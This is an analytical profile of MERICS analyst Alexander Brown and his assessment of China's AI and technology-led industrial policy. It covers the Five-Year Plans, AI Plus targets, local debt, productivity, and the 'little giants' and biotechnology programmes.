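# Alexander Brown's MERICS analysis of China's AI ambitions and technology innovation policy

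## Who Alexander Brown is and which Chinese plans he analyses

Alexander Brown is a senior analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. He works on Chinese foreign economic policy and industrial policy, meaning the subsidies, cheap credit, state purchasing and other measures a government uses to favour chosen industries. He covers artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several technologies, alongside biotechnology, quantum computing and new materials, that the Chinese leadership hopes will bring new economic growth. In *China’s new Five-Year Plan will embrace industry*, Brown (2026) called that strategy a risky bet over the long term.

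Brown has a bachelor's degree in politics and international relations from the University of Melbourne and a master's degree focused on international political economy from Peking University. Before MERICS, he worked for the communications consultancy APCO Worldwide in Frankfurt and Beijing, according to his MERICS staff profile, *Alexander Brown*.

### What he has published

Much of Brown's writing is about single industries or the small and medium-sized technology firms that Chinese officials select for support. The government calls these firms "little giants" and wants them to make specialised parts and materials that China would otherwise import. He has also written about the Five-Year Plans, the Chinese state's main planning documents, most recently with his colleague Andreas Mischer in MERICS's *Domestic obstacles, global opportunities* (2026). The table lists his main publications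 on these subjects, with dates and co-authors taken from MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page.

| Date | Title | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | China's 14th Five-Year Plan: Implications for Germany and Europe | Max J. Zenglein, Gregor Sebastian |
| February 2022 | China relies on "little giants" and foreign partners to plug stubborn technology gaps | none |
| August 2023 | Accelerator state: How China fosters "Little Giant" companies | François Chimits, Gregor Sebastian |
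| November 2023 | Investigating state support for China's medical technology companies | François Chimits, Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, Jacob Gunter, Gregor Sebastian |
| April 2024 | The accelerator state: Small firms join the fray of China's techno-industrial drive | none |
| December 2024 | Policymakers take first steps to curb overinvestment in solar manufacturing | none |
| April 2025 | Lab leader, market ascender: China's rise in biotechnology | Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau |
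| June 2025 | Beyond Made in China 2025 | Max J. Zenglein |
| February 2026 | China's new Five-Year Plan will embrace industry | none |
| July 2026 | Domestic obstacles, global opportunities | Andreas Mischer |

He also co-writes a quarterly review of the Chinese economy and a regular briefing, *MERICS China Industries*, that summarises new policy documents and comments briefly on each. In a January 2023 MERICS video, *Alexander Brown on how industrial policy adds momentum to China’s push*, he called state support key to China's success in solar power and batteries, and expected the government to try the same approach with green hydrogen.

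None of the titles in the table is about AI, and Brown's view of AI comes mostly from his work on industrial policy. MERICS leaves the subject largely to his colleagues Rebecca Arcesati, Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi, who wrote its July 2025 report on Chinese self-reliance in AI. On 26 February 2026, for example, the institute published Brown's comment on the coming Five-Year Plan and a separate one by Arcesati on the plan's approach to AI.

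The briefings come closest to direct statements, but Brown wrote them with others. In May 2023 he, Gregor Sebastian and Kai von Carnap published MERICS's *Forging and foundry industries + AI + Aligning university majors with strategic goals*, which covered draft rules for generative AI from China's internet regulator. The draft required companies to pass a security assessment, take legal responsibility for what their systems produced and keep the output in line with "core values" of Chinese socialism. According to the briefing, such requirements would raise costs and slow China's AI development, perhaps deliberately steering companies away from open-ended chatbots and towards specialised products. The three did not sign items individually, so this is at most a joint judgement, and it concerned a draft. A February 2024 briefing by Brown, Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi, MERICS's *New roadmap for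 future industries + Data as a factor of production*, covered a ministry blueprint that included very large "smart" data centres and humanoid robots alongside quantum computers and 6G equipment.

### MERICS, its funders and the Chinese sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in Berlin in 2013, and the German Foreign Office granted the institute 500,000 euros in 2024 (Stiftung Mercator, 2024). The foundation remains the largest funder, supplying 52.6 percent of a 2024 budget of just under 4 million euros, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page, and has committed 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028. Several German ministries, the European Commission and two British government departments, among others, also funded research and publications in 2024. France and Japan support research under a strategic partnership. Another 240,000 euros, approximately, came from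 56 member organisations, 24 of them private.

MERICS states that clients, partners and members have no influence on its findings. But European governments fund part of its work and are among its main readers, and the institute advises the German parliament and government. Brown writes with that audience in mind. His February 2026 comment diagnoses the state of the Chinese economy and then advises the EU to strengthen its trade defences, which a reader can disagree with while accepting the diagnosis.

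On 22 March 2021 the Chinese foreign ministry imposed sanctions on MERICS, three other European institutions and ten people in Europe, in retaliation for EU sanctions on Chinese officials whom the EU held responsible for human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The ministry accused its targets of "maliciously spreading lies and false information", as quoted in DW's *China sanctions EU officials over Uyghur row*. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations. The heads of other European research institutes protested in SWP's *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021), which described MERICS as the largest European think tank devoted to China.

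The measures barred those affected from entering Chinese territory, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs* (2025). Beijing withdrew them for members of the parliament in April 2025, but MERICS was still on the list on 1 May, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). The sanctions give Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss whatever the institute publishes, and they make research inside China harder. Brown's arguments on the Five-Year Plan rest largely on public documents and published statistics, which others can check.

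### How a Five-Year Plan is made

The 14th Five-Year Plan covered 2021 to 2025, and the 15th covers 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party sets the direction, and the state then turns it into a formal plan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia (FPRI, 2026) estimates that officials began preliminary research for the 15th plan in March 2024, turned to its basic ideas that October and started drafting in March 2025. The party's Central Committee issued its recommendations in October 2025, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the full text in March 2026.

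Hofman (2026), in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, writes that the final plan runs to about 80,000 Chinese characters and held few major surprises, because it continued much of the 14th and the drafters had incorporated the October recommendations. Brown's February comment came out before the congress met and relied on those recommendations, which Hofman's account suggests were a sound basis for a forecast.

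Grünberg and Davey write in *Four key points to keep in view* that the document is a high-level framework, and that its approval starts months of regional and sectoral planning in which officials make the goals more concrete. By late July 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, and several ministries had published plans on subjects such as education, urban renewal and consumption. Provinces including Shandong, Fujian and Hunan had issued their own, as had cities such as Nanjing and Guangzhou. The national plan does not include any sums of money. Local governments account for more than 85 percent of spending in China's main public budget, according to Mischer and Brown's MERICS report, so a lot depends on what provinces and cities can afford.

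To find the priorities in a text with "something for every policy field", as Grünberg and Davey put it, Mischer and Brown look at the order of the chapters, the length of each section, changes in wording from the previous plan and how often certain keywords appear. These are clues to what the leadership wants to be seen to value, but Brown's own example shows their limits. From the order of chapters in the recommendations, he saw that "a strong domestic market" was again among the top three priorities, with industry and innovation. It had also ranked there for the previous five years, yet he found that Chinese households had gained little from it. He therefore compares the wording with figures on spending, household consumption and trade before he draws a conclusion.

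### The 2017 AI plan

China also has a plan specifically for AI, which is older than any of Brown's publications listed above. The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, and *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) provided the whole text in English within two weeks. The plan's three deadlines fall in the final years of the 13th, 14th and 15th Five-Year Plans.

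| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the advanced world level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess AI security |
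| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and ethical norms |

The targets for the core industry imply growth of about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year from 2025 to 2030. The three steps set numerical targets only for industry size. They include no measure of "world-leading", so anyone judging whether China has met its goals must first choose one. The larger figures for related industries are even less precise, since they depend on how much of the economy officials count as driven by AI.

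The State Council's two main reasons for the effort were that AI was a new focus of international competition, bearing on national security, and a new engine of economic development at a time when economic reform was proving "very arduous". Companies were to choose the technical routes and lead in setting product standards, while the government handled planning, policy support, regulation and security. The plan also mentions the socialist system's advantage in concentrating forces on major undertakings. Firms thus compete in a market, but the state decides what they should compete at. Brown examines the costs of this arrangement in other industries.

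The plan ranked China second in the world for scientific papers and patents in AI, and claimed a lead in voice and visual recognition. But it also frankly acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was short of leading researchers, and lagged in high-end chips. Five years later, Washington made those chips hard to buy.

### Self-reliance and new productive forces

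Self-reliance, one of two terms that recur in the later plans, means making key technologies at home so that foreign governments cannot cut off the supply. It was already part of "Made in China 2025", the industrial programme Beijing launched in 2015, but the main purpose then was to keep growth from stalling before the country became rich. Mischer (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, says this changed after 2018, when the United States began a trade war and restricted the Chinese technology companies Huawei and ZTE. In his view, self-reliance in supply chains has since become the overarching objective of Chinese industrial policy.

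The planning documents follow that shift. In May 2020 the party's top leaders introduced "dual circulation", the idea that domestic production and demand should drive the economy, with foreign trade and investment in a supporting role. It became a major theme of the 14th Five-Year Plan, which the congress adopted in March 2021. In October 2022 the US government imposed export controls on the most advanced AI chips and on equipment for making advanced chips in China. Reducing reliance on foreign technology, previously a long-term precaution, became an immediate problem for Chinese AI developers. In a May 2024 policy brief for MERICS, Arcesati argued that the party had long wanted home-grown technology for national security reasons, and that US policy now left China little choice if it was to master AI. The 2017 text supports this reading, in which the controls strengthened an existing policy.

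The 15th plan, adopted in March 2026, keeps the goal but changes some of the vocabulary. Dual circulation is noticeably less prominent, according to *Recalibrating China’s Development Model*, an analysis from the Shanghai business school CEIBS. But Mischer and Brown trace the plan's chapter on the domestic market to the same idea, and count economic security and autonomous supply chains among its key priorities.

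The other term, "new productive forces" (新质生产力, also translated as "new quality productive forces"), is Xi Jinping's name for growth driven by advanced technology. He first used it in September 2023, on a visit to the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. According to Mischer and Brown's MERICS report, the leadership expects the new technologies to raise efficiency across all of manufacturing. Xi has stressed that this does not mean abandoning older sectors. Steelmakers and textile mills are to install AI and other digital tools, and the 15th plan gives such "digital and smart development" higher priority than the 14th did.

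The two aims can conflict. A government that wants secure supply chains has reason to keep steel and textile production at home even where the returns are poor, but Mischer and Brown point out that money spent on modernising these industries is unavailable to emerging ones.

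## Beijing's case for growth through technology, and how Brown reads it

Chinese leaders expect new technology to raise output in both steel mills and emerging industries, so they do not see money for the mills as money lost to emerging industries. This is part of a longer argument that investment in high technology leads to higher welfare spending. Brown summarizes the argument in his February 2026 comment in order to dispute it. Most of the steps also appear in Xi's speeches, but never all in one place, and Xi is much less definite about the last step, higher welfare spending, than Brown's summary is.

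### From productivity to welfare

Beijing's argument begins with its older sources of growth running out. *The Strategic Imperative of Expanding Domestic Demand* (Xi, 2026) reprints a 2015 speech in which Xi warned that China had general overcapacity and that further investment brought diminishing returns. The workforce is also ageing. A country that can add few workers and earns less from each new factory has to get more out of the workers and factories it already has. Economists call this gain total factor productivity growth, meaning the output growth not explained by additional labour and capital.

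Xi (2024), in *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority*, told the Political Bureau, the party's top leadership body, that his definition of the new productive forces included a large rise in total factor productivity. He called this rise their "core sign", according to *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces* (2024), in which CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated the official report. Brookings' *Unleashing "new quality productive forces"* notes that this is a conventional economic measure in an otherwise Marxist vocabulary. Critics can therefore judge the policy by Xi's own standard.

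Xi expects productivity to rise through original and disruptive inventions, which companies turn into new industries and apply in existing ones. Higher productivity lets companies earn more from the same inputs. In Brown's account of the official reasoning, those profits lead to higher wages, more service jobs and more tax revenue, and the government can afford more welfare only after that. In *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee*, Xi (2025) included raising pay in step with labour productivity among the objectives for the 15th plan, but he did not explain what would make employers pass the gains on.

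In *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity*, Xi (2022) justified putting off more welfare spending on the grounds that China was still far behind developed countries and that a government should not raise hopes with promises it cannot keep. He added that even a richer China should not "go overboard with social security" or fall into the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Growth would thus give the government the means to spend more on welfare without committing it to do so. In the same speech, Xi promised gradual increases in basic pensions and argued that higher incomes and better skills would themselves raise productivity. By that reasoning, some social spending should come before the technological gains.

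Self-reliance protects this growth from foreign interference. If a foreign government blocks the sale of a vital component, the factories that need it stand idle, and the profits, wages and taxes they would have generated are lost. In January 2024 Xi admitted that there was "as yet no fundamental change" in China's dependence on others for core technologies. In October 2025 he put greater self-reliance "first and foremost" and described a stable domestic economy as a hedge against uncertainty abroad.

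The best evidence for the argument is what Chinese industrial policy has already achieved. Brookings attributes China's dominance in solar, wind, batteries and electric vehicles to a similar but much less systematic effort, and puts China's share of global manufacturing production at about 30 percent. That record makes it plausible that the state can build up more industries. It is weaker evidence that success in hardware will raise productivity elsewhere. Brookings considers this "far from obvious" because most Chinese economic activity and employment are outside the high-tech sectors.

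Brown grants that the argument sounds convincing in theory. He thinks Xi is convinced that favouring industry best serves China's long-term development as well as its resilience, and does not treat the argument as a cover for geopolitical aims. Brown and Alexander Davey also contributed to MERICS's *China doubles down on innovation course*, a briefing on the October 2025 party meeting. In it, their colleague Katja Drinhausen also stressed the leadership's conviction. She said it believed it had to lead a new technological revolution, and called its plans a "straight continuation" of earlier ones. If Brown and Drinhausen are right, weak consumption alone is unlikely to change the policy.

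### Why steel and textiles stay

Mischer and Brown's MERICS report describes the new productive forces as "a kind of multiplier" for the whole manufacturing sector. China's leadership needs a multiplier because high-tech industries are too small to sustain the economy alone. The 15th Five-Year Plan aims to raise the core digital industries' share of GDP from 10.5 percent in 2024 to only 12.5 percent in 2030, according to the English translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

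The multiplier therefore depends on how widely other companies use the technology. A steelmaker that uses AI to control its furnaces and detect flaws might get more saleable steel from the same ore, energy and labour. Similar gains in thousands of plants could matter more than the growth of the AI industry. But the plan contains no estimate of the effect. Total factor productivity is to "rise steadily", but the plan gives no figure and omits the measure from its table of 20 main indicators. The table does include labour productivity, which companies can raise simply by buying more machines.

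Xi made his remark about not abandoning older industries at a March 2024 meeting with delegates from Jiangsu, a manufacturing province (Cao, 2024, *Xi emphasizes need to develop new quality productive forces*). Drinhausen sees employment and secure supply chains as motives for keeping these industries in China. The chapter on upgrading traditional sectors comes before the one on emerging sectors in the plan's part on industry. The drafters want premium steel, better textiles and more mergers, but they also want to close outdated capacity.

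### New supply and new demand

The leadership applies similar reasoning to consumers. Xi told senior officials in 2016 that "new supply can create new demand". For example, a family with no reason to replace its old car may buy an electric one if manufacturers offer something better. The adopted plan adds that new demand also drives new supply. Mischer and Brown note that this approach assumes households have the money to buy the new products.

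In the same speech, Xi described demand management through taxes, public spending and credit as mainly a short-term tool, and supply-side policy as the way to address structural problems. On this view, investment in better factories is a lasting solution, unlike the temporary stimulus of payments to households. The official idea of demand also includes more than household spending. According to Mischer and Brown, it covers purchases at every stage of production, so a factory that buys robots from another factory adds to domestic demand. An opinion article in China Daily said that "the core of new supply is the development of a modern industrial system."

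Brown concludes that the doctrine leads the party to see less need to support consumption through welfare payments and higher household income. Drinhausen said in the October briefing that the slogan "rings a bit hollow", because social welfare and employment looked like an afterthought in the meeting's first communiqué.

Xi's statements are more mixed than this criticism suggests. In December 2022 he said consumption depends on income, and urged officials to raise spending power, especially for low- and middle-income groups. The 15th plan includes higher minimum wages, wider social insurance and a "marked" increase in household consumption as a share of the economy.

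But the plan's indicators support Brown's reading. The target is for disposable income per person to grow in step with GDP, which would leave households' share of national income roughly unchanged. Consumption could then become a markedly larger share only if households saved less. They might do so with better insurance against illness and old age, but the plan gives no figure for social spending.

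### Ranking the plan's priorities

Mischer and Brown used four textual clues (chapter order, section length, wording and keywords) to identify five priorities in the 15th plan. These are economic security with autonomous supply chains, innovation-driven growth, scientific and technological breakthroughs, industrial modernisation, and a stronger domestic market.

The order of the parts is the easiest clue to check. The table compares the first four parts after the introduction in the translated 15th plan and in the contents of the 14th, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和2035年远景目标纲要*.

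| Position | 14th plan | 15th plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Innovation | Industry |
| Second | Industry | Self-reliance in science and technology |
| Third | Domestic market | Digital China, including AI |
| Fourth | Digital China | Domestic market |

Brown had placed the domestic market in the top three based on the party's recommendations, but it came fourth in the adopted plan, behind the part on digital technology. By his own method, this supports his view that consumers come after industry, although a single place in an 18-part document is weak evidence.

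Keyword counts alone would suggest, instead, that households had become a higher priority. Grünberg and Davey report a MERICS count of 14 policy terms in which "consumption" appeared one and a half times as often as in the 14th plan, though "innovation" and "security" were the most frequent. Anyone using the method therefore still has to decide which clue to trust.

None of the clues can show how much money will follow, since a long section may describe a cheap programme, or what the results will be. The indicator table adds some information about commitment. Eight of the 20 indicators are binding, covering schooling, the environment, grain and energy. Those for growth, innovation and household income are "anticipatory", meaning that the government expects these outcomes but does not make them mandatory.

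### What the plan and AI Plus contain on AI

Most of the AI policy is in Part Four of the EUCLERA translation. One chapter covers the computing power, algorithms and data that developers need. Officials will study whether to build very large computing clusters. They will also buy computing services and try to reduce costs for small companies, and they plan datasets for sectors such as manufacturing, energy and health care. A separate chapter covers rules, including algorithm registration, security assessments and risk management throughout a system's life.

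The chapter between them covers the use of AI under the government's "AI Plus" programme, in science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. Its examples include forecasting renewable power output, breeding crops, assisting diagnosis in local clinics, and using robots for dangerous jobs or in sectors short of workers.

AI-enabled phones, computers and robots are meant to raise consumption, on the theory that new supply creates demand. According to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, the government has added AI-powered devices to its 2026 subsidies for consumer goods. Policymakers hope that buyers will also pay for AI services. The subsidies suggest that policymakers do not expect new products to create all the demand by themselves.

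The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), or "Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the AI Plus Initiative", sets adoption targets that are missing from the plan's indicator table and from its summary of the programme. It calls for the adoption rate of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications" to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The goal for 2035 is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society", but the document gives no percentage for that year.

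These figures refer to kinds of product, though they are often taken for shares of the whole economy. The sentence with the targets leaves unclear whether the percentages count people, companies or devices. If they count companies, 90 percent having one AI tool each would be a very different achievement from 90 percent being reorganised around AI.

Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, regards the numbers as aspirational signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. She would rather measure success by productivity per worker in each industry, which is closer to Xi's own test, than by the number of robots. The signal has reached local government. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）*, the Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan of July 2026, repeats the target of more than 90 percent by 2030 and adds a local goal of over 250 billion yuan for the core AI industries.

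### How central AI is to the plan

Analysts disagree about how much weight the plan gives AI. In February 2026, before the plan was adopted, Arcesati expected AI to feature throughout it and described an "all-in embrace" of the technology. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Chen (2026) found the adopted plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given the success of Chinese models. Caixin's AI-generated summary of the commentary attributes this caution to fears about jobs and adds that state funding favours industrial automation over cutting-edge research.

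The amount of space the plan gives to AI supports Arcesati's view. In DigiChina's specialist forum, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in the 14th. MERICS counted a fivefold increase, probably because it used different terms or rules, but both counts show a large rise. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute went further in the same forum and called AI "the organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation.

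Chen's description fits the parts about ambition and measurement. None of the 20 indicators is about AI. The research section lists AI first, but as one of eight frontier fields alongside nuclear fusion, brain science and space exploration. Officials are to introduce large language models into government work in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". Xi did not mention AI in his January 2024 speech on the new productive forces or in his October 2025 explanation of the plan.

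The wording on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, is cautious too. The drafters promise only "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but according to Trivium China, this was the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer in the DigiChina forum, thinks Beijing is deliberately encouraging research on AGI without relying on its arrival.

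Arcesati is therefore right that the policy is broad, and Chen is right that it is restrained at the technological frontier. "Subdued" poorly describes a plan that brings AI into factories, clinics, schools and disaster relief. But Arcesati's "all-in" also needs qualifying, and she partly does this herself when she contrasts China's focus on practical use with the American pursuit of superintelligence.

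Brown has not taken a side on Beijing's case for growth through technology. In their July report, he and Mischer focus mostly on the use of technology in traditional industries, where China's leaders expect much of the productivity gains.

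## Brown's case that the state-led system is a costly and uncertain bet

Brown does not dispute that China can build strong high-tech industries, and he expects more of its companies to move into advanced manufacturing. But he doubts that households will gain much from it. In his February 2026 comment, he wrote that the strategy puts corporate profits ahead of living standards in the short term. He also sees no guarantee that growth in a few industries will lift the rest of the economy in the long term.

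### Households, jobs and services

Household consumption has averaged 38 percent of China's GDP since 2005, compared with a global average of 57 percent. Social transfers, including healthcare and education by Brown's definition, are about 13 percent of GDP, compared with about 30 percent in the EU. He blames policies that favour companies over families. Banks pay savers artificially low interest so that they can lend cheaply to industry. Weak labour rights hold down the wages of low-skilled workers, and the tax system falls most heavily on poorer households.

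Brown doubts that new technology will change this, because the favoured industries are highly automated. Factories for cars, robots, drones and green technology need few workers, so he expects them to do little for China's large migrant workforce. If so, higher profits will add little to wages. Brown gives no employment figures, but the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* suggests why local officials might not respond to lost jobs. Chen, a researcher at Harvard, points out that most migrant workers are not registered as residents of the cities where they work, so officials there have no formal political responsibility for them. Chen also expects AI to disrupt office work more than manual trades. That would extend the problem to graduates, and youth unemployment was already 16.9 percent in March 2026.

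Brown also worries that the focus on making goods draws capital away from services, where he thinks consumption is most likely to grow. He made a similar point two years earlier in a policy brief, *The Accelerator State* (Brown, 2024), warning that gaming, financial technology or e-commerce might do more for growth than the "hard" technologies officials prefer. His concern is plausible, but he does not estimate how much capital services have lost.

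Moving the money to households would achieve less than the contrast with the EU suggests. In the IMF working paper *Industrial Policy in China*, Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) used company accounts and land records to estimate that subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors cost about 4 percent of GDP a year. If Beijing could turn all of that into social transfers, they would rise from 13 to 17 percent of GDP, closing less than a quarter of the gap with the EU.

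### How much the government is borrowing

In their July 2026 report for MERICS, Mischer and Brown examine what the state can afford. For 2026, the government plans a record main-budget deficit of 5.89 trillion yuan, which it presents as 4 percent of GDP. It also plans to issue two kinds of special bonds, which it records in a separate budget. The deficit figures imply a GDP of about 147 trillion yuan, so the bonds can also be expressed as a share of GDP.

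| Planned borrowing, 2026 | Trillion yuan | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit in the main budget | 5.89 | 4.0% |
| Special-purpose bonds | 4.40 | 3.0% |
| Ultra-long special treasury bonds | 1.30 | 0.9% |
| Total | 11.59 | 7.9% |

The total is almost twice the official figure. Mischer and Brown compare it with France's 2025 deficit, which was one of Europe's highest at 5.1 percent of GDP. The comparison is rough because the Chinese total measures planned borrowing rather than an actual deficit. The Chinese total also omits borrowing by the companies that local governments set up to raise money outside their budgets.

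Those companies matter because local governments provide more than 90 percent of the main budget's spending on industry. Official local debt was 48 trillion yuan in 2024, and estimates of the off-budget debt range from 90 to 110 trillion. Together they equal 102 to 117 percent of that year's GDP. In 2022, monthly interest costs exceeded monthly revenue in 12 of China's 31 provinces and regions. Governments in that position have to cover interest before they can pay for research grants or subsidies.

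Brown wrote in February that industrial policy had increased government and corporate debt. The July report supports this only in part. In it, Mischer and Brown attribute local debt largely to local governments receiving a shrinking share of revenue while the central government gives them more and more tasks. Building industrial parks is one of those tasks, but Mischer and Brown do not separate its cost from that of the others.

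### Involution, profits and research

"Involution" (内卷) is the Chinese term for competition so intense that it drives down prices, profits and wages. It often starts when many local governments support companies in the same industry. The companies can soon make more than customers will buy, so they cut prices to keep production lines running. Local governments tolerate losses that would normally force the weakest companies to close. Kennedy (2026) found in *The Power of Innovation*, a CSIS report, that weak companies face too little pressure to leave the market. Stronger companies therefore have to keep matching their prices.

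According to Mischer and Brown, overcapacity reduced the operating profits of industrial companies from 9.2 trillion yuan in 2021 to 7.2 trillion in 2025, a fall of 22 percent. In 2025, 23.8 percent of industrial companies made a loss, almost double the share ten years earlier. They warn that both companies and the government may have less to spend on research. Loss-making companies may have to cut research to survive, and those the state keeps in business take up loans and subsidies that more inventive rivals could have used.

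Kennedy reports that research spending rose from 2.4 percent of GDP under the 13th Five-Year Plan to 2.7 percent under the 14th, the same years in which profits dropped. The squeeze on research is therefore still a forecast, and it has less support than it did in July.

Industrial profits have begun to recover, rising 0.6 percent in 2025, the first increase in four years. Reuters' *Chinese industrial profit rises in 2025, first time in four years* (2026) credits a government campaign against price wars. In the first ten months of 2026 profits rose 16 percent, according to Xinhua's *New growth drivers fuel China's industrial profit gains* (2026). Electronics accounted for 9.7 percentage points of that increase, because demand for AI computing raised profits from memory chips and related products. Non-ferrous metals such as copper and aluminium added 4.6 points, partly because of AI. The other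 1.7 points came from all other industries, including oil refining and chemicals, which also did well, so the remaining industries' combined profits probably fell. The AI boom has given its suppliers more money to spend on research, but it hasn't ended the problem in other industries.

The size of the earlier fall is also uncertain. The National Bureau of Statistics' *The Profits of Industrial Enterprises above Designated Size* gives growth on a "comparable basis", which can differ from the change in the published totals. The published total for January to October rose 13 percent, from 5.95 trillion yuan in 2025 to 6.74 trillion in 2026, but the official growth rate is 16 percent. A similar adjustment could make the 22 percent fall larger or smaller.

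Another piece of evidence in the July report is unreliable. To show that young people have become less willing to start businesses, Mischer and Brown cite a fall in new start-ups from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, and to 260 in the first eight months of 2024. The figures came from the data firm IT Juzi through the Financial Times. Within days of the newspaper's article, IT Juzi's founder said that the database includes only selected companies and does not show the total number of start-ups, according to Xu's (2024) article for the business outlet Yicai, *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year*. Another data provider told Xu that about 10 million companies of all kinds were founded in 2023, up from 6.8 million in 2018. It also counted 36 percent fewer companies receiving private equity investment. Funding for young companies therefore shrank, but by much less than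 the start-up count suggests.

### Did industrial policy slow productivity?

Mischer and Brown report that growth in total factor productivity, Xi's own test, averaged more than 4 percent a year from 2000 to 2009, 2.3 percent from 2010 to 2019 and 1.7 percent from 2020 to 2023. Kennedy writes that productivity is essentially no longer a significant source of growth. The two accounts conflict, since 1.7 percentage points would be about a third of recent economic growth, but either would be a problem for Beijing. Slower productivity growth can also reduce research spending indirectly, because company income and tax revenue then grow more slowly.

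None of this shows that industrial policy caused the slowdown. Mischer and Brown attribute much of the earlier growth to urbanisation, as people moved from farms to more productive work in cities. These gains shrink as fewer people are left to move. The last period also includes the pandemic.

Garcia-Macia and colleagues used a model to estimate one part of the effect directly, and found that industrial policy lowers total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent by putting labour and capital in the wrong companies. This is a loss in the level of productivity and does not recur every year. Ten years of growth at 4 percent would raise productivity by 48 percent, while ten years at 1.7 percent would raise it by only 18 percent, leaving it about 20 percent lower. Misallocation of this kind can explain only a small part of such a gap.

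Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?*, even found a benefit from cheap credit, using tax data on Chinese companies from 2009 to 2020. Lenders favoured industries with high profit margins, which previously had too little capital. They estimate that without this credit, the productivity lost to misallocation in manufacturing would have been 5.5 percent instead of 2.9 percent. The loans also kept more failing companies in business, but in their model the benefit outweighed this harm.

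The two results are compatible because the IMF estimate covers several policies, while Chen and colleagues looked only at credit within manufacturing. Their finding therefore does not bear on Brown's complaint about services, but it is evidence against any general claim that the state wastes the capital it directs. Brown wrote that industrial policy had fuelled debt "rather than boosting productivity". This is easier to defend, because national productivity growth has not picked up even though the policy may have helped some industries.

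### How officials choose small companies

Brown's most detailed work on how the state picks companies concerns the "little giants", the subject of a 2023 report he co-wrote. His 2024 brief describes four tiers through which firms can rise. Provinces select "innovative" small firms and, above them, "specialised" ones. The best can become national little giants and later "manufacturing champions", which lead the market for a particular product. By early 2024 there were about 98,000 specialised firms, more than 12,000 little giants and 1,200 champions.

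Officials judge a firm on its growth, patents, research spending and focus on a niche product. Little giants must also work in a priority industry or help replace imports. The status lasts three years, so a firm has to keep performing to retain it. Little giants get subsidies, cheaper loans, state investment, help from universities and an easier route to the stock market. They made up 40 percent of new listings on the Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing exchanges in 2022.

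Leaderdrive, which makes precision gears for robots, shows how official labels, subsidies and financing work together. It became a little giant in 2019 and a champion in 2020, and by 2021 it had the second-largest share of the Chinese market for its main product. In 2022 it received 14 million yuan in subsidies but had 310 million yuan in loans, and its stock market listing raised 1.1 billion yuan. The official label may be worth more for the lenders and investors it attracts than for the subsidy itself.

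Brown examined 44 robotics companies from the first two groups of little giants to see how well the selection works. Between 2016 and 2021, they received subsidies, state-guided investment and cheap debt worth about 13.7 percent of their revenue each year. About one in four appeared to miss the criteria or contradict the programme's purpose. Nine were wholly owned by larger companies, two were too big to count as small or medium-sized, and two had performed poorly. Brown suspects that there were too few suitable firms, that local officials used the scheme for their own priorities, or that personal connections influenced the selection.

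The sample covers one industry and shows that officials make mistakes. Brown did not compare these companies with similar ones that received no support, so the sample does not show whether the money made the other three-quarters more inventive. He concedes that the programme may be an improvement if the funds would otherwise have gone to large firms.

### Success in biotechnology, with a weak home market

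In *Lab leader, market ascender*, a report on biotechnology, Brown and Groenewegen-Lau (2025) present some of the best evidence that China's state-led system is not simply wasteful. They followed the industry from government plans and research funding through scientific papers, patents and clinical trials to sales. They combined MERICS's analysis of policy documents with data from international organisations and industry.

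They found that public research funding probably exceeded 20 billion yuan in 2023 and that the results were impressive. China produced 61 percent of the world's most-cited papers in synthetic biology that year. Its international patent applications in biotechnology rose from 119 in 2010 to 1,918 in 2023, compared with 1,369 from the EU and 3,721 from the United States. China was involved in 29 percent of new clinical trials and Europe in 16 percent.

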